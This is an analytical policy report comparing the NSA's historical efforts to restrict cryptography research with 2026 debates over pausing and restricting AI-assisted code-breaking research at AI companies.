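For an encryption design such as RSA, the answer depends on whose security counts. Publication helps a bank protect its messages from thieves, because the bank gets a cipher that many outsiders have tried and failed to break. It helps the thieves little, because a good cipher does not depend on hiding its design. But the NSA was worried about foreign governments hiding their plans. It saw those governments as the ones misusing the research, and it could not develop a defence, because nobody can repair a sound cipher so that only the NSA can read it. The test supports Hellman if the main danger is theft from companies, and Inman if it is the loss of foreign intelligence. Inman later came to think that the new codes had done less harm than he feared, which suggests that the danger to intelligence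 was smaller than it looked in 1977.

Eavesdroppers can immediately use a paper on how to break a cipher, while the cipher's users may have to replace their machines, which could take the NSA decades. But users won't replace their machines if they never hear of the weakness.

For AI, Shevlane and Dafoe cite software that imitates voices, which criminals had already used to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The attack works because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, a useful habit that no software update can change. Automatic detection might help, but it could mean monitoring calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Detectors may also need frequent retraining. Grover's makers found that after they filtered out the articles their detector could recognise, it had more difficulty with the rest unless they trained it on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe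 tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research does.

Their conclusion fits AI that imitates people better than AI that finds flaws in software. A software company can use flaw-finding AI to repair its own products and send the repairs to customers over the internet. Much then depends on whether the company gets access before attackers do, which is an argument for staged release rather than permanent secrecy.

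### Restricting knowledge that is already outside government

Leung's conclusion that restriction becomes futile is well supported for papers. Hellman gave his talks at Cornell, and Gilmore sent Merkle's paper to thousands of sites. Leung treats Merkle's case as important evidence because, in her account, the NSA demanded that the paper be suppressed and withdrew the demand once the text had leaked. The withdrawal is doubtful, since the agency said at the time that it had no record of reviewing the paper. But the leak alone shows that a request could do little once copies were circulating.

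Controls on products lasted much longer. Leung quotes the FBI's concession that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products within the United States. The controls became less effective as foreign companies caught up. In an industry count from the early 1990s, 210 encryption products were made abroad and 288 in the United States. The government still kept strict controls until about 2000, more than twenty years after the Meyer letter. Leung therefore predicts that governments will gain control over AI, partly through export controls, and that researchers will lose influence.

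AI has more in common with those products than with the papers. A competent programmer could turn the RSA paper into a working cipher on an ordinary computer, but training a large language model takes chips, data and money that a paper does not supply. Developers can publish their ideas and still withhold a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They can also withhold the ideas, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it declined to disclose GPT-4's size or training method. This secrecy may only delay others, as the Brown students showed with GPT-2, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them as easily as a paper.

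The NSA also had decades of secret work to protect in 1977, whereas universities and companies developed modern AI largely in the open. A government that restricted AI would be trying to take control of knowledge it had never held.

### Whether voluntary review could work for AI

A more hopeful reading of the episode is that voluntary review can work in a small field. Researchers sent hundreds of papers to the NSA, which objected to few of them, and relations improved. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that this success depended on conditions peculiar to cryptography: a small community, a competent agency that used the technology itself, and few troublesome papers.

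AI as a whole is too large to meet the condition on size. Cryptography produced fewer than 100 papers a year, while NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. AI researchers are also not all in one country. Leung notes that China announced in 2017 that it aimed to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Chinese researchers would have no reason to send their papers to an American agency.

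The most advanced work is much more concentrated. Wasil and colleagues counted only 18 publications on OpenAI's research page for 2022. They expected that, at the rate companies were then publishing, a review board at a leading company would need to examine only three to ten major decisions closely. A reviewer could handle that number but would miss work published by universities and smaller companies.

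No government agency is to AI what the NSA was to cryptography. The possible harms include fraud, propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and each calls for different expertise. Companies hold much of the knowledge needed for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a company like Facebook, which has to deal with misuse on its own platform, may be more likely than the attackers to discover the relevant research independently. Code-breaking by AI is an exception because the NSA has expertise in it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's 2026 dealings with AI companies over such work to "a secret regulatory regime".

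Dangerous AI papers are hard to recognise, so it is hard to say whether they are rare. According to Leung, the National Science Foundation told the NSA in 1977 that monitoring cryptography proposals was bound to miss some of the results the agency would find most troublesome, because these tended to be chance discoveries in theoretical computer science. AI has a similar problem. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a 2022 DeepMind paper, known as Chinchilla, on how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. The paper describes no attack, so a reviewer looking for instructions that a criminal could follow would have let it through. But Wasil and colleagues think it may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful models.

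A voluntary system gained some time in biology, where conditions were less favourable. In 2011 a US advisory board asked scientists to remove details of their methods from a paper on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Like the NSA under the 1981 plan, the board could only ask. Leading researchers agreed to pause such experiments for about a year while officials and scientists worked on new safety rules. The journal Science eventually published the paper. Wasil and colleagues regard the time gained as valuable, but they also report that some scientists have said they would have published papers even if the board had advised against it.

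### Pressure without legal force

The NSA also affected research without having the legal power to do so, as when Cipher Deavours withheld his Enigma article. Critics of restrictions treat such effects as harmful, but the 2025 draft treaty relies on something similar. It suggests that governments begin with publication and funding, since "most researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", and predicts that putting dangerous research outside accepted social norms would have a large effect.

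NSA pressure changed what some individual cryptographers did but did not stop the field from growing. Leung describes new degree programmes and more company jobs for cryptographers in the 1980s.

The treaty's supporters could fairly reply that cryptographers did not believe the NSA, whereas scientists have held back work when they saw the danger themselves. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard led colleagues in withholding papers that would have sped up work on an atomic bomb, starting with one of his own in February 1940. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who discovered a new strain of a lethal nerve toxin and left its genetic sequence out of their paper, but shared it with colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. Inman could not show cryptographers the danger because his evidence was classified. AI researchers can examine much of the evidence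 about AI, but they disagree about what it means.

### Review by the author's employer

AI companies already review their own researchers' work before publication. As of 2022, DeepMind had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. Another lab classified its information as secret, private or public, and gave staff only what they needed for their work.

These arrangements differ from the 1981 procedure mainly in who decides whether to publish. The NSA was an outsider, and an author who disagreed with it could appeal to a five-member panel, with three members appointed by the President's science adviser. The author could then publish regardless of the panel's advice. A company's researcher usually cannot publish without the company's permission, so Merkle's experience at Xerox is a closer precedent than the Study Group's plan.

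An employer's motives are also harder to separate than those of the NSA, which gained nothing commercially from delaying a paper. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, it cited both competition and safety, and outsiders could not tell how much each had mattered. Commercial interests can also favour publishing too much, since papers and new models attract investors and talented staff.

Wasil and colleagues propose review boards made up mainly of employees from a company's technical safety, governance and security teams. The boards could consult outsiders, and each company would decide whether its board's advice was binding. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that members might fear retaliation for opposing a release their company's leaders wanted. They also address the risk, which the 1981 plan ignored, that an author who agrees to wait may lose the credit. They suggest that researchers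 put a dated copy of a sensitive paper in a private archive and release it when another team publishes the same result, or after a set period.

The NSA saw a manuscript only when it was finished and on its way to a journal. A company has the advantage of being able to consider the risks before the research begins, when changing course is easier and fewer people know the results. But outsiders may then never learn that the research took place. In 1981 an author at least knew what the NSA had asked for and could complain publicly, as Davida and Adleman had done. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not be free to do the same.

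## The NSA's 2026 request that AI companies pause cryptography research

In 2026 the NSA reviewed papers and reportedly also asked AI companies to pause cryptography research. Most of what is known about the request comes from news reports published between November 30 and December 7, which cited unnamed sources. The government and two of the companies have confirmed the discoveries behind the request, but none of them has announced a pause.

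### Discoveries, a pause and a warning

According to VandeHei, who names no sources, the companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and "to a lesser extent Google" told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work.

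Reporters differ on which companies paused. According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, The Information first reported on November 30 that OpenAI had held back from cryptography research, and The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. Citing the Times, Faisal (2026) adds in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the request was some weeks old and that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with it. On December 6 VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

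The most definite account is Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story that also appeared on December 6. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request and that Google's research had effectively stopped in November. One of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) instead dates the NSA's order to just before its public warning of December 2. That date must be wrong if the companies had already paused at the NSA's request weeks earlier.

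All three companies probably restricted some of their work, but it is less certain that they stopped completely. The request the Times described allowed for a small team. Anthropic also published papers in late November on possible attacks on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the newest encryption standards, although those papers may describe work it did before October.

The government's warning was mainly a call to adopt post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break RSA and similar systems. In June President Trump had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching. On December 2 the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said jointly that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use." They saw no "immediate and widespread threat"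 to that cryptography but wanted government and industry to upgrade quickly. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

In a separate notice the same day, the NSA warned of a "significant threat" and urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up the switch immediately. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts. They may be compatible, because the NSA's notice covered quantum computers as well as the new discoveries. The agency also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they could. A weakness that nobody can exploit for ten years is therefore a serious threat to military secrets that must be kept for thirty, even though it poses no immediate threat to an online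 shop.

The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, claims more than the NSA did. The agency told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that it did not say anyone had broken or weakened them. The agency even suggested RSA with longer keys as a stopgap. Bitcoin nevertheless fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption.

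In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies named no algorithm, but said that the federal government's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. They had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule.

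The companies defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act", and did not mention a pause. But they had consulted the government about what to disclose, so this omission is only weak evidence that there was no pause.

### The rules the NSA was considering

The same two sources told Reuters that the NSA was weighing lasting restrictions and had shared its proposals with AI companies. Under the proposals, people in the industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would be less able to use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI-assisted code-breaking. OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to impose the limits on users. They said in their joint statement that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks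 on widely used cryptography.

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant these as formal government requirements, how widely it planned to apply them, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptographic technology. It is also unclear what would count as "sensitive" work or a "significant" finding, or whether the rules would cover a university that uses a company's model.

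The legal basis is no clearer. The government often requires security clearances for private employees who do sensitive work for it, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. A company that studies ciphers with its own money and computers is not doing government work. Patent secrecy orders and export law, the NSA's legal tools in the 1970s, would be as hard to apply to such a company's research as they were to academic papers.

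The NSA may not need a law, though. If the reports are right, it obtained the pause by asking, and the companies have reasons to stay on good terms with it. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models".

### The arguments over restricting the research

One argument for a pause is that China might steal the work. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared this and notes that the companies are responsible for their own security. Limiting access to findings makes theft harder, but only a pause ensures that there are no new ones to steal.

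OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on December 6 that the government was right to claim the final say over how companies conduct code-breaking research and who sees the results, calling it a "huge national security issue." He described encryption as something of a special case, so he was not endorsing the same authority over all AI research. A person could agree that the government should decide and still think the NSA decided badly.

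Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, and that adversaries could make them whether or not American researchers slow down. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, similarly told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

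One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures apply to cryptography, the pause has used up more than half of the American lead there. But the 90-day estimate is for AI models in general, and Chinese labs could be closer or further behind in cryptography.

Much therefore depends on whether Chinese labs would have to steal the results or could find them independently. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, though they have not said whether these were the same ones. This suggests, but does not prove, that other labs with similar models could find some too. A pause could also help if it gave users time to switch to safer encryption before anyone developed a practical attack. But the June order gave agencies until 2030 and 2031 to move even their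 most important systems, so a pause of a few months would cover only a small part of that time.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, is more concerned about the defenders. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that if researchers are less able to look for weaknesses, consumers, businesses and the government will be more exposed to attack. Castro points to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 and that would have given government agencies keys to every user's messages. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the system, and the administration eventually abandoned it.

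Castro also recalls the Snowden leaks of 2013, which exposed the NSA's secret influence over a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys. The standards agency later withdrew the method.

Both cases concern systems that the government wanted people to use, so they are only indirect evidence about limits on research. But Blaze was an outsider who found a flaw in a government-endorsed system. If an outsider tried to do the same today using a commercial AI model, the model might refuse to help.

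The 2013 leaks also support a doubt Soghoian raised about the NSA, which both breaks codes and protects them. Wheatley quotes him as saying that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." If the agency saw new weaknesses first, it could warn Americans sooner, or it could read foreign messages for a while before warning anyone.

Altman does not speak for the whole industry. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading industry figures and independent experts insist that research controls would harm national security.

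### One weakness under two procedures

Reuters and Castro both compared the proposals with the 1990s. Reuters wrote that a clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since that decade, when the government tried to control the export of encryption programs. The NSA's voluntary review of 1981 is a closer match in one respect, because it dealt with research rather than products. The comparison with 1981 below is this report's own and uses an invented case.

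Suppose a mathematician at an American AI company uses one of its models to find a way to break a widely used cipher in a few weeks on rented computers.

The 1981 procedure would not have required her to tell the NSA. If she chose to, she would have sent her manuscript to the agency and a journal at the same time. The NSA would almost certainly have asked her to withhold it, perhaps without fully explaining why. She could then have appealed to the five-member panel and published the paper regardless of its advice. Her employer could still have stopped her, as Xerox stopped Merkle. If she published, the cipher's users and anyone who wanted to attack them would have learned of the weakness at the same time. If she agreed not to publish, the procedure would not have made anyone responsible for warning the users.

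Under the reported rules, the NSA would be involved much earlier. A company researcher looking for a cryptographic weakness might need a clearance before she could start, and the company might have to seek an exemption for a foreign colleague or take them off the project. A professor who tried the same research with the company's commercial model might get no help from it. If the company researcher found a weakness, the NSA would see it first. This would address two of the agency's complaints about the old procedure, that authors could bypass it and that a journal's referees might already have the text, but only for researchers the rules covered.

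Reuters did not report how long the NSA could take to review the finding, whether it could forbid publication, or whether the mathematician or her company could appeal. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it. If the government classified the mathematician's finding, it would make the final decision about publication instead of her and the journal.

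Reuters also did not report who would warn the cipher's users. The events of December suggest that the NSA and the company might agree on a public warning without technical details. Users could act on such a warning in December because post-quantum encryption already existed, and they could switch to it without knowing which older method was weak. If the flaw were in a post-quantum standard, users would have no obvious replacement, and outside cryptographers could not design one without knowing what was wrong.

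Anthropic's handling of its lattice papers was closer to the 1981 procedure. Matishak and Martin report that the company showed its results to outside cryptographers and the government, then published them for others to check. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, which made them easier to publish. It has withheld its methods for the other weaknesses, which affect cryptography already in use.
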